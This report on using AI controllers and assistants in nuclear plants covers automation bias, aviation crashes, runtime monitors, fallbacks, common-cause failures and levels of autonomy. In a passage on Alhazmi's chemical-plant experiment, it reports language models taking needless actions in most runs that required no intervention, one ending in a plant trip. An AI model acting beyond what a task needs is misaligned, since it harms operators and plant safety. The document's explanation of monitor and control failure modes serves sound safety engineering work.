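A 90% threshold leaves a one-in-ten chance of finding an effect where none exists, while many fields allow only one in 20. The correlations are very weak. The analysis also appears to treat every task as a separate observation, although each person performed many tasks, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

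The size of the effect needs checking. Park and colleagues read the coefficient of 4.119 as meaning that students' error probability was 4.119 times higher on automated tasks. A logistic regression coefficient normally gives the change in log odds, which would make the odds of an error about 60 times higher (*e*^4.119). If the researchers had already converted the coefficients into odds ratios, their reading is roughly right, because errors were rare.

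The correlations do not show which reading is correct. If half the tasks were automated, a correlation of about 0.1 could reflect an increase in the error rate from 1% to 4% or from 0.03% to 1.8%. A higher error rate per task also might not mean more errors in total, since automatic rod control involved fewer tasks than manual control.

The researchers' observations of the students are more informative than the coefficients. During startup, participants had to use bypass valves to keep the core below 399°C, or the reactor would shut down. Many students stopped watching the temperature while the rods moved automatically. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise protected the licensed operators from this problem. That may be true, but the operators' coefficient has the same sign as the students', and a group of 20 may have been too small to show a modest effect.

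### When AI gives doctors and nurses bad advice

Medicine has better data on how experts respond when AI is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%.

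Experience helped a lot, but the very experienced group still misjudged 54.5% of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. They would probably have misjudged some of these without AI, since they also made errors when the suggestion was right. If a reactor supervisor missed the same share of errors, an AI system that erred once in 1,000 decisions would produce an unnoticed error about once in 1,800 decisions.

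In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods tested three AI tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used the tools on ten past cases, according to TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while an inaccurate prediction made it fall sharply.

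*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports researchers' conclusion that hospitals should test AI and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A nuclear regulator would have the same reason to ask for such tests. If an assistant is right in 99% of test cases, the average result gives almost no information about how crews behave when it is wrong.

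Excessive reliance on a machine's advice, often called automation bias, does not appear in every experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that matched their own jobs. Reactor crews would also be experts doing their own jobs, but so were the radiologists, so expertise does not guarantee that people will avoid the bias.

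The design of the task also seems to matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels and were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort. A control-room display would probably encourage the same behaviour if operators could approve advice with one click but had to write an explanation before rejecting it.

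It may also help if people reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, warns that nuclear reviewers who routinely see the AI's output first may follow wrong advice or take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public made an initial judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The recorded rate of following wrong advice was 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. Both rates are far lower than the radiologists' error rates, but the tasks and scoring differed too much to attribute the gap solely to making a judgment first.

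### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two aviation cases show different ways supervision can fail. In the first, the automation suddenly handed control to the crew. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

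The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the right action seem wrong. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

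On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation kept acting when it should have stopped. A function called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the function out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots kept pulling the nose back up without knowing what was pushing it down, until they lost control. A second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346.

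More practice in manual flying might have saved Air France 447. It would have helped the Lion Air crew less, because they needed to know that MCAS existed and how to turn it off. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told pilots about MCAS, and the crew switched off the electric motor it used, but they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at high speed. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

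A nuclear plant could face both problems. An AI controller might reach the edge of its operating envelope during an accident and hand control to a crew that has not run the plant itself for months. The controller might also keep adjusting valves in response to a false reading while the crew looks for a fault elsewhere.

### What supervisors can do that automation cannot

People have also recovered from failures like these. In October 2008, a Qantas A330's flight computers twice pushed its nose down off Western Australia because of false sensor data. The dives injured more than 100 people, but the pilots regained control and landed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same MCAS problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor and completed the flight, but they did not mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew could not learn from it.

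Reactor crews have shown a similar ability, as when the seven Halden crews misled by stuck gauges eventually started emergency cooling anyway.

Bye argues that people should stay involved because some design assumptions will always prove false, and cites the 737 MAX as an example of too much faith in technology. This argument applies most strongly to slow accidents, in which a crew has time to notice that the plant is not behaving as its designers expected. It is a weaker reason to have a person approve thousands of routine adjustments.

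Supervision also makes someone accountable. An operator can explain a decision to investigators and can lose a licence for a reckless one, which gives them a reason to check the AI's work carefully. But holding the operator accountable can be unfair if they had no real chance to catch the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

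### Time, information, skill and authority

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes damage. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds, which proved unrealistic when several other warnings were going off. Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build a plant where this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Nuclear protection systems already respond automatically to such failures. For slower tasks, designers could use simulators to measure how long crews take to recognise an AI error, and assume in the risk assessment that crews will not catch errors that leave them less time than that.

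Supervisors also need information that does not come only from the AI. An operator who sees a diagnosis but not the pressure and water level behind it can judge only whether the diagnosis sounds plausible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that displays showing what the automation was doing improved performance when it controlled individual components, but not when it carried out procedures. A language-model agent working through an emergency procedure would be closer to the second case.

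Operators need practice to keep their skills, so Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator training if that is not possible. Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea", in which an assistant would randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In a live control room, bad advice could also cause an accident.

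Planting errors in simulator sessions would be safer and would show how many the supervisors miss. By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, demonstrating a miss rate below 1% would require about 300 planted errors with none missed. Crews who met that many errors would come to expect them, so their miss rate would probably be higher on the job than in the simulator. Instructors could get a more realistic figure, but only by spreading the errors over years of ordinary training.

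Authority means the supervisor can stop the AI without asking permission, using controls that work in the conditions where they are needed. The Ethiopian crew had permission to override MCAS but could not move the trim wheel. In a power plant, the obstacle may be the cost of lost production. If managers reprimand operators for every unnecessary override, operators will override less often and let more of the AI's errors through.

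## Limiting the damage an AI controller can do

A plant can be safe even if its AI controller occasionally gives dangerous commands, as long as other equipment stops them from doing harm. Bye suggests that the safety claim could rest on conventional systems that run alongside the AI and that engineers already know how to test. This approach works only if the AI and the protective equipment don't fail for the same reason, and it works best for narrow control tasks.

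### One bad command and four barriers

In an example with invented numbers, a reactor is at 95% power and its AI controller tries to pull a control rod out by 60 centimetres when 2 would be enough. Each centimetre adds half a percentage point of power, so the full movement would take the reactor to 125%.

1. A limiter, which is a simple program between the AI and the rod motor, allows at most one centimetre a second and ten centimetres per command. The first command raises the power only to 100%, but the AI immediately repeats it.
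2. A runtime monitor checks whether the plant is still inside the controller's operating envelope. When the power reaches 104%, the monitor orders a switch to another controller.
3. The fallback, a thoroughly tested conventional controller, takes over and drives the rod back in. The switch takes four seconds, during which the power climbs to 106%.
4. If the monitor or the fallback fails, the power keeps rising until the protection system drops all the rods at 109%.

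The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to succeed:

latest switching point = protection limit − (fastest rise × response time) = 109 − (0.5 × 4) = 107%

The limiter makes this calculation possible because it caps how fast power can rise. If the rod could move ten times as fast, the latest switching point would be 89% power, which is below the level where the reactor was already running.

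*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper about mobile networks, describes the common error of assuming that the fallback can recover from every safe state. At 108%, the reactor in the example is still within its limit, but the fallback can no longer keep it there. The fallback also needs more control over the plant than the AI has, or it may be unable to undo the AI's actions.

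Engineers call this pairing of a capable controller with a verified backup a Simplex architecture, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its use in self-driving cars. Developers could retrain the AI without repeating the whole safety argument, because that argument would depend on the monitor and the fallback. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reports that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for retraining the AI this way.

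### Tolerating any output

In its March 2026 report for Britain's nuclear regulator, Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone. A safety case would therefore have to cover the whole system around it. Developers could argue that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other equipment or people would prevent harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds.

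To show that a plant can tolerate any failure of an AI controller, engineers must show that the plant stays safe whatever the AI outputs. They can cap the output with conventional software, or fit a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. If the AI controls several things, every combination of permitted settings has to be safe. For example, each of two valves might be safe to open fully on its own, but opening both at once might drain a tank.

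The limiter in the rod example fails this test because the AI can repeat its command. A limit of ten centimetres on the rod's total travel would pass, since the power could never exceed 100%. But that limit might prevent the larger movements a reactor needs over several hours as xenon builds up.

Adelard points out that a random number generator could also be safe within tight enough limits. Developers would still need to show that the AI works better than a conventional controller, or there would be no reason to install it.

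A limiter can also adjust its limits as conditions change. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a program that passes on only as much of a requested power change as the plant's temperature limits allow. In a simulation, it halted a power reduction after about 347 seconds to keep a heat exchanger within its limits. When the limits later loosened, it let the power fall further.

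### What the monitor watches

Where the plant cannot tolerate every output, Adelard describes three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the AI's inputs are within the range it can handle | The range may be hard to define, especially for images or many readings at once |
| Health | Signs inside the AI that it is uncertain | Usually relies on the AI itself |
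| Behaviour | Whether the AI's outputs stay within safe bounds | Cannot recognise every wrong output |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. It also warns against treating an AI's confidence score as a probability. If the score is 99%, engineers can't assume a 1% failure rate in a risk assessment.

The report distinguishes a safe region, where the plant stays safe, from an effective region, where tests have shown that the AI works. The operating envelope should lie inside both. The edges of these regions are hard to find when a plant has many interacting variables, and the AI may still fail at isolated points inside the effective region.

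A monitor that is too loose lets the plant reach a dangerous state, while one that is too strict removes most of the benefit of using AI. In the rod example, acting at 108% would be too late, and acting at 96% might disconnect the AI after every small fluctuation.

Adelard expects the AI to hand over to a person in most cases, because a plant that had a conventional program for the same task would probably use it instead. Power control is an exception, since conventional controllers already do it well enough to serve as a fallback. No such program exists for diagnosing an unfamiliar accident, so the crew would have to take over, possibly with little warning.

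### Do the checks work?

Checking commands in advance worked well in one reactor simulation. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to adjust the boron in a pressurised-water reactor as electricity demand changed. The networks copied a slower controller that calculates the best action by repeated simulation. The aim was to keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within five percentage points of its target.

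Before the plant carried out a network's commands, a program simulated the next 30 minutes. If it predicted that the plant would break the limit, the slower controller took over. The table shows how many runs stayed within the limit throughout.

| | Familiar changes in demand | Sudden reversals, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 94–97% | 10–26% |
| Network with check and fallback | 99.8–99.9% | About 98.6% |

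The check rejected only 1.6% of commands in familiar conditions and 3.1% in unfamiliar ones, so a few bad decisions seem to have caused most of the failures. But the table covers only runs that the slower controller could complete within the limit, so every run had a safe course at the start. Even so, about one in 70 runs in unfamiliar conditions broke the limit. That rate may be acceptable if a protection system backs up the check, but it would be far too high if the check were the last barrier. The check also depends on an accurate model of the plant.

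In separate tests, the researchers used changes in demand that even the slower controller could not follow without exceeding the limit. The networks exceeded it by about as much as the slower controller did when they had the check and fallback, and by at least 20% more on average when they did not.

Checking commands one at a time can miss a dangerous sequence. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The models could change targets within set limits, switch on existing control loops and start approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. A program simulated most proposed actions six hours ahead, and automatic trips stopped the plant if it crossed a hard limit.

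The plant tripped in three of 156 runs, although the checking program had approved every action the models carried out. In one run, a model took five actions over nearly six hours in response to a disturbance that would have corrected itself. A vessel ran low and tripped the plant about seven hours after the last action, just beyond the period the program had simulated. Alhazmi recommends checking whole sequences of actions and handing over control when the plant stops behaving as forecast.

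The experiment gives little evidence that the checks themselves prevented trips. The main model, Claude Sonnet 5, completed all 39 of its runs and did so again when Alhazmi removed the checks. Full conventional control also completed all 39 and produced about 12% more.

The models also acted unnecessarily in 40 of 60 runs that needed no intervention, although only one of these ended in a trip. In a small pilot, Alhazmi added a stricter gate to discourage needless actions, and the share of time the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to about 41%.

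### How much protection independence buys

Suppose an AI controller gets a dangerous command past its limiter, monitor and fallback 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the frequency of an unprotected event is:

0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years

An ordinary-sounding controller can therefore be part of a very safe plant. But the result depends on the assumption that whatever made the AI fail has no effect on the protection system. If *s* is the share of dangerous commands whose cause also disables protection, the frequency becomes:

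0.1 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1/10,000)

| Share of dangerous commands with a shared cause | Unprotected event |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | Once in 50,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | Once in about 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 | Once in about 100 years |

If a shared cause is behind one dangerous command in 100, making the AI ten times more reliable would improve the result to about once in 10,000 years. Removing the shared cause would improve it to once in 100,000 years without changing the AI. Engineers should therefore look for shared causes before spending years refining the model.

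Sensors are the most obvious shared cause of failure. If the AI and the protection system use the same power detectors and all of them read low, the AI will raise the power and the protection system will not detect the rise. One faulty detector out of four would not disable protection, but the same calibration mistake on all four could. Monitors have this problem too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat a planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera images.

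Software can link two systems in less visible ways, such as through a flawed component from the same supplier or a network connection that lets an attacker reach both. A one-way data link, like the one at Purdue's PUR-1 reactor, closes off the network route. In Alhazmi's experiment, the language models and the checking program used the same simulator, so an error in it could have misled both.

Sharing a power supply matters more for cooling the reactor after shutdown than for stopping the chain reaction, since the control rods fall when their mechanisms lose current. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) cites a risk assessment of Westinghouse's AP600 design. In that assessment, losing a support system such as service water or compressed air typically shuts down the reactor and impairs equipment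 that removes heat. An AI system in charge of those services could cause a shutdown and weaken the cooling at the same time.

Cetiner and Ramuhalli set rules for the autonomous controller of a small reactor that Oak Ridge was then planning. The controller was not allowed to perform any safety function, interfere with a safety system or override an operator. Once the protection system acted, interlocks would disable the controller.

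Even a fully independent protection system can respond only to what it measures. If it measured only total power, it would miss the uneven heating that the Michigan controller's opposing drum movements would cause in a real core.

### Why passive cooling helps

Passive cooling removes decay heat without pumps. In one arrangement, water heated by the core rises because it is less dense, gives up its heat in a tank higher up, and sinks back to the core. The flow continues as long as the core is hotter than the tank. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without AC power or any action by operators.

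This lowers the reliability that a controller needs, because fewer of its failures can lead to a damaged core:

tolerable frequency of control failures = tolerable frequency of core damage ÷ chance that cooling fails

Suppose designers will accept core damage from a control failure followed by a cooling failure once in a million years. If the backup cooling fails one time in 100, control failures that need it can happen at most once in 10,000 years. If passive cooling fails one time in 10,000, they can happen once in 100 years. A few decades of experience across a fleet of reactors could provide useful evidence about a rate that high.

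Passive cooling can handle decay heat, but the chain reaction still has to stop. In some reactors, physical effects stop it too. In 1986, engineers in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown of EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor, and turned off its main pumps at full power. As the core heated and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the power fell before any fuel was damaged.

Cetiner and Ramuhalli think regulators will probably accept autonomous microreactors only if they have a high degree of passive safety and little radioactive material that could escape. These features could also allow a smaller staff and a remote control room. But the forces that drive passive cooling are weak, so trapped gas or a partly closed valve can stop the flow. Designers would need to keep an AI controller from operating any valve that the passive cooling depends on.

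### When the barriers do not help

Limiters and monitors can block a bad command but can't replace it with a good one. In conventional tests on Alhazmi's chemical plant, doing nothing kept the plant running in only one of 11 upsets in feed composition. In the other ten, a checking program that rejected every proposed command would lead to a shutdown.

The same command can also be right in one accident and wrong in another. Cutting back emergency injection was a mistake at Three Mile Island, but it is necessary after a steam generator tube rupture. A fixed rule against it would have helped at Three Mile Island but would keep a ruptured tube leaking. A barrier that handled both cases would depend on a correct diagnosis of the accident, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

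Shutting down also carries risk, because the plant then relies on cooling equipment to remove the decay heat. If the cooling fails after one shutdown in 100,000, a monitor that causes one needless shutdown a year would add a one-in-100,000 annual chance of a cooling failure. That is as high as the frequency of unprotected events in the earlier example with independent protection.

A monitor that checks the plant every second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would cause about 32 unnecessary interventions. Repeated shutdowns stress pipes and valves as they cool and reheat, and crews may stop taking the monitor seriously. Managers might then raise its thresholds, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that doing this merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

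Most of these barriers do not stop an AI from giving people bad advice. A limiter could block an AI controller's command to stop the emergency injection. But a language-model assistant could persuade the crew to stop it, and licensed operators need the authority to do so in accidents such as a tube rupture. Adelard similarly notes that diagnostic tools with no connection to safety equipment can still affect safety through the people who read their results. A plant could run the same forecast on an operator's command and display a warning without blocking it, but the crew would still have to decide whether to believe the warning or the assistant.

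## Choosing the level of autonomy for each task

Designers can choose a different level of autonomy for each task in a plant. They can let a machine do one task alone, have it advise on another and keep it out of a third. Scales of autonomy describe these options but do not show which is right. The choice depends mostly on how soon someone must act, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone could notice the mistake and undo it. These considerations favour conventional automation for the fastest safety actions. The case for AI is stronger in slower work, where a person has time to check its output or where limits keep its mistakes small.

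### What people and machines do better

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with machines to help plan the future of air traffic control. The ten psychologists judged that each had several advantages:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
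| Recognising patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Calculating and reasoning deductively |
| Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The 1951 report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. It described some of these judgments as little better than informed opinion, and noted that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. AI doesn't fit this division. A language model can recall relevant facts from a vast amount of text and suggest an improvised repair, which only people could do in 1951. It is also less dependable than a simple program at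 doing a routine task the same way every time. Designers therefore have to compare the crew with a particular program, because machines no longer share one set of strengths.

Critics often object that such lists treat people and machines as interchangeable and give each job to whichever does it better. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, so comparing them task by task is a mistake. Moving one task to a machine also changes the tasks left for people. If a program takes over feedwater control because it is smoother than an operator, the operator's new job is to watch the program, which people do badly.

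HFES, the American professional society for human factors, describes a method that partly answers this objection. Engineering psychologists start from the system's goal, work out which functions it requires, and predict whether automation or a person would perform each one more reliably and economically. Most of the functions they assign to people still need some help from a machine, so few tasks are done entirely by one or the other.

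Fitts and colleagues wanted operators to have active and interesting work, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead of people monitoring machines. Railways had already done something similar, with people keeping the traffic moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

The same idea would suit a control room. Most of the Korean crews' switch errors were forgotten actions, and the crews rarely corrected such errors. If a supervisor ordered a valve closed and it was still open a minute later, a conventional program could detect this and remind the operator. The operator would stay in control of the plant, and a false reminder would do little harm.

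### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the best-known scale of autonomy in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Cetiner and Ramuhalli reproduce a version from Sheridan's 1992 book, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
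4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts on its own and always tells the operator afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the operator only if asked.
9. It acts and decides whether to tell the operator.
10. It decides everything and ignores the operator.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose a program proposes to close a valve while the operator is busy with another alarm. At level 5 the valve stays open, and at level 6 it closes. Level 6 is safer only if a delay would do more harm than closing the wrong valve.

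The scale is mainly about choosing and carrying out actions. An alarm filter that hides 90 out of 100 alarms does neither, so it is hard to place, although it affects everything the crew does next. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this by rating four stages separately. Here is how three systems might score:

| Stage | Protection system | Tube-rupture assistant | Remotely operated valve |
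|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High | None |
| Analysing it | High | High | None |
| Deciding what to do | High | Low | None |
| Acting | High | None | High |

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose among the options. Designers would first consider how each option would affect operators' workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. The 2014 meta-analysis gives weak support for treating analysis and decision as separate stages, since failures seemed to do more harm when the automation had been choosing actions.

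### The British and American nuclear scales

Two shorter scales are specific to AI in nuclear plants. Adelard proposed one with four levels in its report for Britain's regulator. The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has five, including a Level 0 for no AI. The table matches them as closely as possible.

| Adelard | NRC | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Level 1, insight | Finding a report of a past event |
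| Advice | Level 2, collaboration | Suggesting which steam generator is leaking |
| Limited control | Level 3, operation | Adjusting one valve within fixed limits |
| Full autonomy | Level 4, fully autonomous | Running the plant without supervision |

Adelard's scale separates limited control from full autonomy mainly by how much the AI controls, while the NRC's separates Levels 3 and 4 by whether a person oversees the AI. An AI that ran a whole plant under supervision would therefore be near the top of Adelard's scale but at Level 3 on the NRC's, the same level as a supervised program that adjusts a single valve.

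The American scale also has a gap between Levels 1 and 2. Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect safety or control, and Level 2 covers recommendations. An AI that summarises plant readings during an accident fits neither level, because it makes no recommendation but a bad summary could affect safety. Adelard would classify this use as "information", and points out that a missing fact can be much harder for an operator to spot than a false one.

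A higher level of autonomy is not always harder to justify. Adelard notes that engineers may be able to list the ways a single-valve controller can fail, such as by setting the flow too high or too low. Nobody could make such a list for a language model that gives free-text advice. If the crew tends to follow that advice, a tightly limited controller could be safer than the language model, even though the controller has more autonomy.

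A protection system acts without anyone's approval, but it is at Level 0 on the American scale because it uses no AI. The NRC uses the word "autonomous" only for systems whose behaviour comes from training. To a safety reviewer, whether a system's behaviour comes from training matters more than whether an operator has to approve its actions.

Terms for the human role can be just as confusing. Adelard uses "human-in-command" for an AI that performs only specified tasks, and only on request. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the same term for people setting the goals and limits within which the AI operates. The AI has almost no initiative under the first meaning but could have a great deal under the second, so a purchaser who asked for a "human-in-command" system would need to say which was meant.

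Even when the levels of autonomy are clearly defined, designers need to look at the task before choosing one. Level 6 could be sensible for adjusting a pump but reckless for releasing radioactive gas. Cetiner and Ramuhalli treat the level as a design decision that involves weighing smaller staffs and more flexible operation against complexity and safety. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* describes regulatory guidance that addresses autonomy together with the consequences of an AI failure.

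### What should decide the level

Time can rule out some arrangements immediately. If the plant needs a response in two seconds, a person cannot approve it. With more time, approval may help, but it costs something even when the operator is competent. It reduces the number of failures only if

*m* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *r* + *d*

where *m* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the operator catches and corrects, *r* is the share of correct proposals that the operator wrongly rejects, and *d* is the share of cases in which approval comes too late.

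Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the operator catches half of those errors, which prevents failures in 1% of cases. If the operator also rejects one correct proposal in 200, that causes failures in about another 0.5%. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if it comes too late in fewer than about one case in 200. An operator could probably meet that standard with three hours to decide, but might not with three minutes and a hundred alarms. The formula counts every failure as equally bad, so designers would have to give more weight to the worse ones.

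Consequences and reversibility are related but separate. An unnecessary shutdown can cost a utility a great deal of money, but the plant can restart, whereas nobody can recover radioactive gas once it leaves the building. When an action is reversible, the operator can correct an error after seeing its effect. In the American training data, crews received far more unsatisfactory ratings on non-standard actions they could not undo than on those they could.

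Starting a safety action is often safer than stopping it, so designers can let more people or machines start it than stop it. Under British guidance, operators should be able to start a safety system early but not cancel one that is working correctly.

A task also has to be clear enough to specify and test. Adelard observes that if engineers could write a simple rule for the correct decision, conventional software would probably be the better choice. The tasks that need AI therefore tend to be harder to hand over safely, because engineers have trouble saying what a correct answer is. The main exceptions are tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as planning a sequence of power changes that a simulator can verify.

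The level of autonomy should also depend on the fallback and the operator's chance of detecting an error. It is reasonable to allow more autonomy when the fallback is a proven controller that can take over within a second than when it is a crew that would need 20 minutes to understand the situation. Adelard warns that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no symptom. It expects designers to reduce an AI's autonomy in some cases so that operators can keep adequate control.

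Adding up scores for these considerations would be misleading, because one very bad score can determine the level of autonomy by itself. A task that requires a response within two seconds needs automation, even if an operator could judge it well. If no one can automate it reliably, the designers should change the plant.

### The 30-minute practice

Nuclear designers have long applied the time criterion through a rule that if an accident needs a safety action within about 30 minutes, the plant should perform it automatically, and the safety analysis should not rely on the crew. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains how the rule works and where the 30-minute figure comes from.

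The 30-minute figure is a design principle based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. ONR acknowledges that the figure is "not based on a systematic analysis" of the time operators need, which would differ by event and plant. The Halden experiments support the general concern about early mistakes, but they do not show that 30 minutes is the right figure. Seven crews missed their five-minute deadline because an indicator was wrong, and more time with the same reading might not have helped.

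Versions of the practice differ:

| Source | Minimum time | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| British guidance | About 30 minutes | When the plant indicates to the operator that safety action is needed |
| Western European regulators' association | 30 minutes, with any earlier action justified | At the initiating event |
| IAEA guidance | A conservative time that designers must justify for each reactor, for example 30 minutes in the control room and 60 minutes elsewhere in the plant | Not specified in the rule |

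If a pipe starts leaking at noon and the first alarm sounds at 12:05, the European version would let the analysis count on the crew from 12:30 and the British version from 12:35. In the United States, the NRC's *Issue 27* records that reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures had raised doubts about which safety actions had to be automatic, and the agency made the question part of its work on criteria for operator actions. An American industry standard provides criteria for calculating a minimum response time for particular actions, instead of one figure for all of them.

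In the British method, the analysis assumes that the crew starts acting either at 30 minutes or when it is ready, whichever is later:

completion time = larger of (30 minutes, time the crew is ready) + time to carry out the action

Suppose emergency cooling must start within 45 minutes of the alarm and takes the crew eight minutes to start. Even if the crew finishes its diagnosis after 18 minutes, the analysis gives no credit for action before 30 minutes, so it puts the start of cooling at 38 minutes, with seven to spare. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes, cooling starts at 48, which is too late. The designers would then have to automate the action, speed up the diagnosis or extend the 45 minutes, for instance with a larger tank of cooling water.

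This limits how much an AI assistant can shorten the calculated completion time. Cutting the diagnosis from 18 minutes to ten would still leave a completion time of 38 minutes. If the assistant cut the diagnosis from 40 minutes to 20, the plan would pass, but only if the designers could show that the assistant was dependable enough. Actions needed in less than 30 minutes would remain automatic in both cases, and conventional equipment already performs most of them.

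Under ONR's guidance, operators may start a safety system before the automatic signal or try to restore one that has failed. But in the first 30 minutes they should not be able to disable a working system while it is still needed. This restriction would have delayed the crew's mistake at Three Mile Island, though possibly by only half an hour. In an accident where a steam generator tube ruptures, it could prolong the leak.

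Older plants can, however, rely on earlier action if they justify it case by case, and a crane driver who only has to stop the crane may be credited with acting much sooner. The rule covers accidents that the plant was designed to withstand. For severe accidents, and in probabilistic risk assessments, analysts use their best estimate of how long people will take. ONR still advises considerable caution about relying on quick action in severe accidents, because operators will have met such conditions only in exercises and limited simulations.

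### Four tasks compared

The table applies these criteria to four jobs in a large pressurised-water plant. Venting containment means releasing gas from the strong building around the reactor so that rising pressure doesn't break it.

| | Emergency shutdown | Following electricity demand | Diagnosing a tube rupture | Venting containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Tens of minutes | Usually hours |
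| Harm from a mistake | Severe if it fails to act | Small within limits | Moderate to severe | Severe either way |
| Reversible? | Yes, by restarting | Mostly | Often, at first | No |
| Can engineers specify and test it? | Yes | Mostly | For known accidents | Only partly |
| Fallback | Manual shutdown and separate equipment | Conventional controller | Procedures based on symptoms | Passive vent, where fitted |
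| Could a person detect an error in time? | Often not | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Reasonable choice | Conventional automation | Machine control within limits | AI advises, crew decides | AI forecasts, people decide |

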